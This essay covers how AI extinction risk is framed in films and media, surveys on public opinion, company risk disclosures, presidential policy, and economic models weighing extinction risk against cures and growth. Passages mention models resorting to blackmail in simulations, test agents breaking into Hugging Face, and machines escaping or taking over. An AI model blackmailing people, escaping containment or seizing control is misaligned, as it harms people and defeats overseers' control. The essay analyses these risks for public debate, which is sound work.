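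Films came up again in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, the presenter Scott Detrow said that *The Terminator* had very clearly laid out the danger that AI, if given too much power, will seize control and come to kill you. Yudkowsky complained about this mistake, since the film shows only what its writers decided would happen. Detrow added that he didn't think AI was anywhere close to seizing nuclear silos.

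His colleague Geoff Brumfiel made a more careful comparison, naming one specific likeness that listeners could check. He chose *Ex Machina* because the audience realises at the end that it never knew what the robot Ava was thinking, and he had felt the same when reading the strange messages that the Hugging Face agents sent one another. The likeness is only partial, because investigators could read much of the agents' reasoning, whereas Caleb, who tests Ava in the film, could never read hers. Brumfiel said he didn't know what to make of the warnings, and doubted that we were headed for "The Terminator" just yet.

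### A Terminator in every article

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 open letter, has struggled with the Terminator films' image of AI for years. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days a Terminator appeared in "every article that came out about our work". That is an exaggeration, since some stories about the 2015 letter showed other robots, but her complaint is fair because the letter had nothing to do with killer robots. Javorsky says real AI systems have "no malevolence", the trait that the Terminator image suggests most strongly.

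The institute responded by paying for different stories. Teams in its worldbuilding contest imagined a central AI that shares out goods fairly, digital nations without territory, and government programs that argue for peace. It also held a television script contest with the group Hollywood, Health & Society. In one winning script, AI serves all the residents of a town equally, and a rare murder unsettles them.

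Putting a murder in utopia was probably wise, because a script needs conflict. Prize-winning scripts reach far fewer people than *The Terminator* did, and a contest can't make a studio film them. Javorsky's reason for the contests is that people can't steer towards a good future they have never imagined. One of the institute's programmes supports hopeful fiction and another calls for superintelligence to be prohibited, so the institute promotes both pictures. These aims are consistent if the hopeful stories are about AI that people can control.

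### Do the words matter, or the subject?

Critics also object to phrases such as "the model thinks", which they say make software sound like a person and lead people to overestimate it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on Americans recruited online between January and May 2026. They collected 900 responses and kept the 815 from people who passed a reading test.

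Four groups each read three neutral articles explaining AI. Two groups read about language models and two about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. For each subject, only one group's articles described the system in human terms. For example, one version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them".

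A fifth group read about severe risks in excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's research on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. Everyone answered questions before and after reading. The table gives the average change on five-point scales.

| What people read about | People | AI is good for society | Safety testing works | People may lose control |
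|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, in human terms | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, in plain terms | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, in human terms | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, in plain terms | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Severe risks | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

Human-sounding language made little or no difference to the opinions that Hou and colleagues measured. With the two subjects combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 opinions and was unclear on the other.

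The articles about severe risks lowered readers' view of AI's effect on society from 2.25 to 1.85 and their trust in safety testing from 2.17 to 1.85. For the first drop, the data fit a real change about 147,000 times better than no change. The evidence for the second was strong but much weaker.

The statements about losing control were harder to agree with after the reading than before it, so the drop in that column doesn't show that warnings reassured people. People first responded to statements such as that AI can influence opinions, and afterwards to ones such as that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among those who had read about severe risks. This suggests that the warnings raised fear of losing control, although Hou and colleagues compared each reader's answers only with that reader's earlier ones and called the result inconclusive.

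Hou and colleagues measured the changes immediately after about half an hour of reading and didn't check later whether they had lasted. Some people may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Repeated exposure to human-sounding language could also have an effect that researchers can't detect in one sitting. For a single article, though, an editor's choice of subject seems to matter much more than the choice between "thinks" and "processes".

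### Is doom good advertising?

AI companies promise cures for diseases such as cancer and warn of catastrophes such as human extinction. Many critics think both messages help attract investors by making the products seem extremely powerful.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who responded to evidence of harm in the 1950s by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies protect themselves from regulation by flooding public debate with possible future risks. A writer in *Undark* magazine asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than dealing with the harm its products do now.

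Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, which requires a prospectus that both attracts investors and warns them. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports on a draft that Reuters had seen. In it, Anthropic argued that AI could reshape the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did, and wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risks took up about 80 of the draft's 261 pages, or 31%, compared with 14% of the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI.

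The public version followed, with 93 of its 335 pages on risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a line from the founders' letter to investors, "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". The line fits the critics' theory very well because it uses the danger as evidence of the power. The company also presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the danger, so investors can feel that buying shares helps prevent a catastrophe.

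The pages on risk are much weaker evidence, because an honest company and a cynical one would both have filled them. American law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and shareholders who lose money may sue over one that a company left out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu of the Wharton School, who sees the risks as a governance issue that could affect all of society, not an ordinary technology risk. He said that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that its abilities could outpace its safety.

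In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi, who takes existential risk very seriously, complains that the company mentions it only briefly, plays the danger down "quite a lot", and tries to sound like a normal business. If fear sold shares, we would expect Anthropic to emphasize the danger.

The theory works better for some warnings than for others. A warning that a model is brilliant at hacking also advertises it to armies and security firms that want to hack, but a warning that a model ignores its instructions gives customers a reason to stay away. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). He said that "model misbehavior" raises doubts about whether such companies can grow, and that small investors have every reason to question their path.

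OpenAI has also backed some of its warnings with decisions that postpone income. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company held back a new model after poor results in safety tests, and that Altman signalled it wouldn't go ahead with its share sale amid growing safety risks. A sceptic could answer that releasing a model that had failed its tests might have cost more, and that holding a model back can bring publicity. OpenAI got a great deal of attention in 2019 when it called an early language model, GPT-2, too dangerous to release in full. It released the full model nine months later.

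Marketing explains the warnings of individuals less well. According to NDTV, Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested, giving up shares he would have owned if he had stayed. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the danger. Good and Bostrom were warning about superintelligent machines long before either company existed, so the fear can't have started as marketing.

The companies' actions give the critics a stronger argument. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to the Hindustan Times, and chief executives who called for a slowdown went on releasing models. People who don't believe their own warnings would act this way, but so would people who believe them and think a less careful rival would otherwise take their place. The second explanation is very convenient for the companies.

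The companies' warnings therefore look mostly sincere, though the companies still word them to serve their own interests. A commercial motive wouldn't make a warning false. A locksmith profits from saying that your lock is easy to pick, but you can test the lock to see whether he is right.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Undark also complains that attention to a future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and false information. The science journal Nature made this argument in a 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether the discussion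 pushes other subjects aside.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in 2024, using ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. Participants saw five items about catastrophe, five about present harms, or five about benefits, while a control group saw none. In the first and third experiments, people rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

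Headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms also rose, although it should have fallen if people had only a fixed amount of worry. The increase was 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, and the 0.12 could easily be chance given how many comparisons the researchers made.

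One result suggested that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed the usual standard for significance after correction for the number of comparisons. The third experiment, which was larger, asked the same question and found a rise of 0.11, which is indistinguishable from no change. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

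This is good evidence that scary headlines don't make people stop caring about biased software. It doesn't test whether they divert time and money from the problem, which matters more to many critics. A person can rate every danger as serious, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to discuss. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI at Bletchley Park that concentrated on the most advanced systems. Nobody knows whether it would otherwise have held a summit about biased decisions or none at all.

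The content analyses give some reason to doubt that stories about extinction have displaced much other coverage in the press. If extinction appears in 7% of coverage and harm to society in 51%, editors who dropped every mention of extinction would gain little space for other topics.

### Two presidents at Camp David

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer, starts what he thinks is a game, and nearly causes a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the weekend it opened. Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. A few days later, Reagan told the plot to a meeting of advisers and members of Congress, then asked General John Vessey, his most senior military officer, whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told Reagan the following week that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought.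 In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

In Kaplan's account, the film prompted a question that led to a review, and officials spent 15 months on the result. That is a more modest claim than the common one that the film created American cybersecurity policy. Some experts had been worried since the 1960s. One of them, Willis Ware, had advised the screenwriters, so Reagan was partly hearing an expert's warning through the film.

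Congress's use of *WarGames* is better documented. A House committee played a clip from the film at a hearing in 1983, and a House report on computer crime cited it the next year. The directive and the new computer crime law both dealt with people breaking into computers. The film's other danger, a machine that can't distinguish a game from a war, had much less effect on policy.

The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is weaker. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a rogue AI called the Entity tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. AP reported that Biden watched the film at Camp David before he signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

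Biden was already worried about AI. The White House had published principles for AI in 2022 and had called in the heads of AI companies in May 2023. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, it announced that it was drafting the order. The film may have strengthened his feelings, but there is no sign that it changed the order. AP also mentioned that he had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, which may have affected him as much as the film did.

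Warnings from researchers can be easier to trace. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading scientists and company heads, that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September. She also used the hopeful picture, telling members that AI would improve healthcare.

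### Trump and "super intelligence"

Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order when he returned to office in 2025. In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower AI development and Altman and Elon Musk agreed, Trump rejected the idea of guardrails. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as asking only for a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". AP reported later that month that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

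During the same weeks he began using the vocabulary of the people he was dismissing. On 25 September his government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Four days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

No existing machine clearly meets Bostrom's definition, so the term probably means little more than very powerful AI in these titles. It makes a programme sound important without committing anyone to a view about takeover. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

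Trump's actions were less dismissive than his words. The talks with China came with a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. He called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

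## When would the hoped-for benefits justify the risk?

Trump wants the United States to build powerful AI quickly, Amodei wants to slow down, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence altogether. Each position implies a view about how much risk is worth taking for cures and wealth. Economists and philosophers have tried to work this out, and their answers depend heavily on what people would gain. Greater wealth seems to justify only a small chance of extinction, while much longer lives could justify a large one. Even then, people might do better to wait a few years and take a smaller risk.

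### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes average consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. Each year people use it, there is also a 1% chance that it kills everyone, a figure he calls "completely made up". He asks how long people should keep using it.

To compare money with lives, Jones starts from a common American estimate that a life is worth about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. People should go on using the AI as long as

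*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *v* is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, and *g* is the growth rate. At first, another year costs 0.01 × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. If the risk were 2% a year, the cost would be 12%, and people should stop immediately.

Even at 1%, they should stop eventually. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. When *v* reaches 10, another year is no longer worth the risk. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

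Under what economists call log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. In that case, *v* rises so slowly that people should use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time.

Now suppose that well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Life today scores 6, doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. In that case people should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%.

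Economists describe this difference with a risk-aversion coefficient, which is 1 for log utility and 2 for the second example. Jones also worked out the largest one-off risk worth taking for permanently faster growth, with and without longer lives.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | Years of use at 1% risk a year | Total risk over those years | Largest one-off risk worth taking for 10% growth | The same, if lives also double in length |
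|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the last two columns) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even immediate, infinite wealth wouldn't change the middle row much. Going from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half that gain anyway, so the limit is about 7%. With log utility, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and it is a good reason not to trust log utility when the stakes are this high.

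### Longer lives

The last column of the table assumes that AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. A second century of healthy life might be worth nearly as much as the first, whereas a second car is usually worth less to its owner than the first. Jones also counts a death from cancer and a death from AI as the same loss, so preventing many cancer deaths can make up for a chance of deaths from AI.

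On these assumptions, the hope of ending disease justifies far more risk than the hope of wealth. The very poor are a partial exception. Jones points out that extra consumption is worth much more to them, so they might reasonably accept a bigger risk to escape poverty. But closing the extreme poverty gap would take less than 1% of what the world already produces, so nobody should have to risk extinction to close it.

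Jones compares using the AI with never using it, and assumes that without it the death rate stays at 1% for ever. This overstates the AI's benefit if ordinary medicine would also lengthen lives, even if more slowly. He also leaves out safety research, and says that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

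If people can reduce the risk, they have to decide how much to spend on doing so. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person a year. This is the value of removing the whole risk, so the right amount to spend depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

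### Bostrom's operation

Bostrom has warned about superintelligence for decades, but his latest paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), mostly argues against long delays. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares our situation to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die even if nobody builds superintelligence.

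He first considers a choice between building it now and never building it. He puts the average remaining life at 40 years. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he estimates that people would live for about another 1,400 years, until an accident or something similar killed them. Building it then increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. That is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

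The 97% limit depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. When Bostrom discounts the future by 3% a year, the limit in the simple choice falls to about 44%. He doesn't present 97% as an acceptable risk, and most of his paper is about when to build superintelligence.

A delay gives researchers time to make the machine safer, but people die in the meantime. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculated without discounting. The yearly falls in risk are proportional, so a 10% fall reduces a 20% risk to 18%.

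| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Build now | Build now | Build now |
| 10% | Build now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits in the table are for a large risk that safety research reduces at a moderate speed. If the research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, only a short wait is needed.

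Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. So he would be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing the system widely.

This plan assumes an unreleased machine is fairly safe to study. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and a more capable machine might escape at the same stage. The plan also requires developers to stop when they are closest to enormous gains and most afraid of their rivals. Bostrom says the leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

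### People who don't exist yet, and people nobody asked

Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this startling because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make philosophers take future generations seriously. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström fears that policymakers will treat Bostrom's result as advice, even though Bostrom says it doesn't support any particular policy.

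Counting future generations can completely change the answer. Suppose humanity could last another million years. A five-year delay uses up 0.0005% of that time, so it would be worthwhile even if it cut the chance of extinction by only 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom acknowledges that his 2003 paper reached a similar conclusion about long delays.

A defender of his new paper could say that people who are never born lose nothing, whereas a woman who dies of cancer in 2031 loses a great deal. Philosophers have argued about this for decades. But someone could give future people much less weight than living people and still reject a 20% risk of extinction, because there could be so many of them.

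In Jones's model, giving the future more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk can instead rise above 90%, because every later generation lives longer too. The higher figure assumes that people would never get those longer lives without AI. If medicine would lengthen lives as much by 2150 anyway, delaying AI would harm only the generations before then.

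Häggström's other main objection is about consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody can opt out when a company launches a superintelligence. He accepts that requiring all eight billion people to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also suspects that few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, although Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

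Waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose from an early launch, and that a society that gives priority to the worst off should move faster. A dying man might accept a 50% risk of death. That would be a good reason to let him try an experimental drug, but it doesn't give him the right to impose the same risk on a healthy child in another country.

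### What a five-year wait has to achieve

A much simpler calculation than Jones's or Bostrom's is enough to compare some of the current proposals. Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if people build superintelligence now, *p*₁ the risk after *d* years of safety work, and *m* the yearly death rate. Counting only people now alive, waiting leaves more of them to enjoy the benefits if

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *m*)^*d* > 1 − *p*₀

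In an invented example, the death rate is 1% a year and building now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, so building now leaves 90% of people alive on average. If waiting five years to work on safety cut the risk to 4%, 0.96 × 0.99⁵, or 91.3%, would be alive on average, and waiting would be the better choice. If the work cut the risk only to 6%, the figure would be 89.4%, which is worse than building now. The two choices are equal when the work cuts the risk to about 5.4%.

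| Length of wait | Risk now 2% | Risk now 10% | Risk now 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Must fall almost to zero | Must fall below 8.2% | Must fall below 28.6% |
| 5 years | Waiting loses | Must fall below 5.4% | Must fall below 26.4% |
| 10 years | Waiting loses | Must fall below 0.5% | Must fall below 22.6% |
| 20 years | Waiting loses | Waiting loses | Must fall below 14.4% |

Roughly speaking, each extra year has to cut the risk by a percentage point, or a little less when the risk is large.

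The answer depends heavily on the assumed death rate. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population, so 1% is slightly too high. Bostrom uses 2.5%, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years but has about three times too many people dying in the first few. At his rate, and with a 10% risk now, a five-year wait would do more harm than good even if it removed the risk completely. His case against waiting a few years is therefore weaker than his tables suggest.

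The formula leaves out future generations, consent, and everything people enjoy before the benefits arrive. It makes waiting look worse than it is by treating a woman who dies peacefully at 95 during the wait as no better off than a child whom a machine kills tomorrow. But it ignores the wars and engineered plagues that a friendly superintelligence might prevent, so it understates the case for building now. It also assumes that superintelligence would bring the cures at once and that somebody can make everyone wait.

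### Fast, slower or not at all

If only people now alive count, someone who thinks the risk is 2% or less has a good reason to build quickly. Waiting five years would mean the deaths of nearly 5% of people, which is more than removing such a small risk could save. About a quarter of AI Impacts' respondents put the risk at 1% or less.

Trump has a different reason for speed. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If a rival country will build the machine anyway, a country that waits alone may not reduce the risk. But if the machine is likely to escape from whoever builds it, building it first brings little benefit. A race also lets the least cautious competitor choose the risk for everyone. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity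 to accept, and that selfish people who want to save their own lives should accept even more.

Amodei's proposal needs the smallest improvement in safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he knows the harm a delay can do, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he thinks capabilities are now advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If the risk is 10% now, a two-year delay only has to bring it below 8.2% to be worthwhile, which anyone who thinks safety research works at all should find plausible.

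Amodei's plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, then speed limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that includes countries such as China. The first step has gone furthest, since Anthropic has committed to it and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The later steps would slow development more, but they have met opposition. Trump rejected them, and Alberto reports that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Global Times had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Support from rival companies was limited too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

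In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also objected to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how people build it. This is a fair warning about *p*₀ and *p*₁, which stay equal if nobody improves anything during the wait. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, a wait of a year or two won't be nearly enough.

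The 2025 statement would prohibit superintelligence only until the public supports it and scientists reach a consensus that it is safe. Sanders's bill would ban it permanently and separately pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that he announced the bill on 3 September and is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

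The bill also defines superintelligence broadly enough to cover AGI. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, the term includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. MeriTalk reports that individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could be forced to close. The bill would also have the United States seek international agreements against superintelligence. It would normally need Trump's signature to become law, and he rejects far milder limits.

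No permanent ban can pass the waiting test, because nobody now alive would get the benefits. Its supporters need a different argument, such as that future generations' interests justify it, or that the machine would almost certainly kill everyone. A temporary ban is easier to defend. For someone who puts the risk at 95%, as Yudkowsky and Soares might, a 20-year wait is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 94%.

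The statement's conditions could in practice make a temporary ban permanent, because researchers who disagree this much may never reach a consensus. Bostrom worries about that, and also that a ban would move the work into secret or military projects or require worldwide surveillance to enforce. These dangers are real, but they concern how well a ban would work, and someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction without one might reasonably accept a lot of surveillance.

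### Can people get the cures without superintelligence?

The calculations that accept a large risk in exchange for much longer lives assume that superintelligence is the only way to extend life that much, or at least by far the fastest. If narrower systems could deliver many of the same cures, superintelligence would add less benefit and justify less risk.

Bostrom accepts this point. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might prefer to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time, because their risk of dying during the whole wait would be no more than about ten years' risk at today's death rates. Even a smaller improvement would make waiting less deadly. If better medicine halved the death rate in the waiting formula to 0.5%, a ten-year wait would result in the same share of people dying as a five-year wait does now.

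He doubts that this will happen soon, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. But drugs that a superintelligence designed would need testing too, and in most of his models the death rate falls as soon as it launches. Slow trials are therefore a poor reason to prefer superintelligence to narrower systems, unless superintelligence could also make the trials much shorter.

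Some of the narrower systems already exist. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, a task that doesn't involve deceiving people about its identity, and the AI-designed lung drug rentosertib is in a Phase III trial. Neither is close to a cure for ageing. If that takes thousands of separate discoveries, researchers may need machines that can plan a whole research programme. A narrow system can also be dangerous, since one that designs medicines might help someone design a poison.

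Much of the recent progress comes from general models. Anthropic's Claude models designed working protein binders, and they also write software and hold conversations. Senator Bernie Sanders's office says the new regulator would supervise the removal of "dangerous capabilities" from AI systems. That might work for a specific skill, such as designing viruses. It would be much harder to remove the ability to plan for months, get round obstacles and persuade people to help. A machine would need those abilities to run a cancer research programme, and could also use them to take over.
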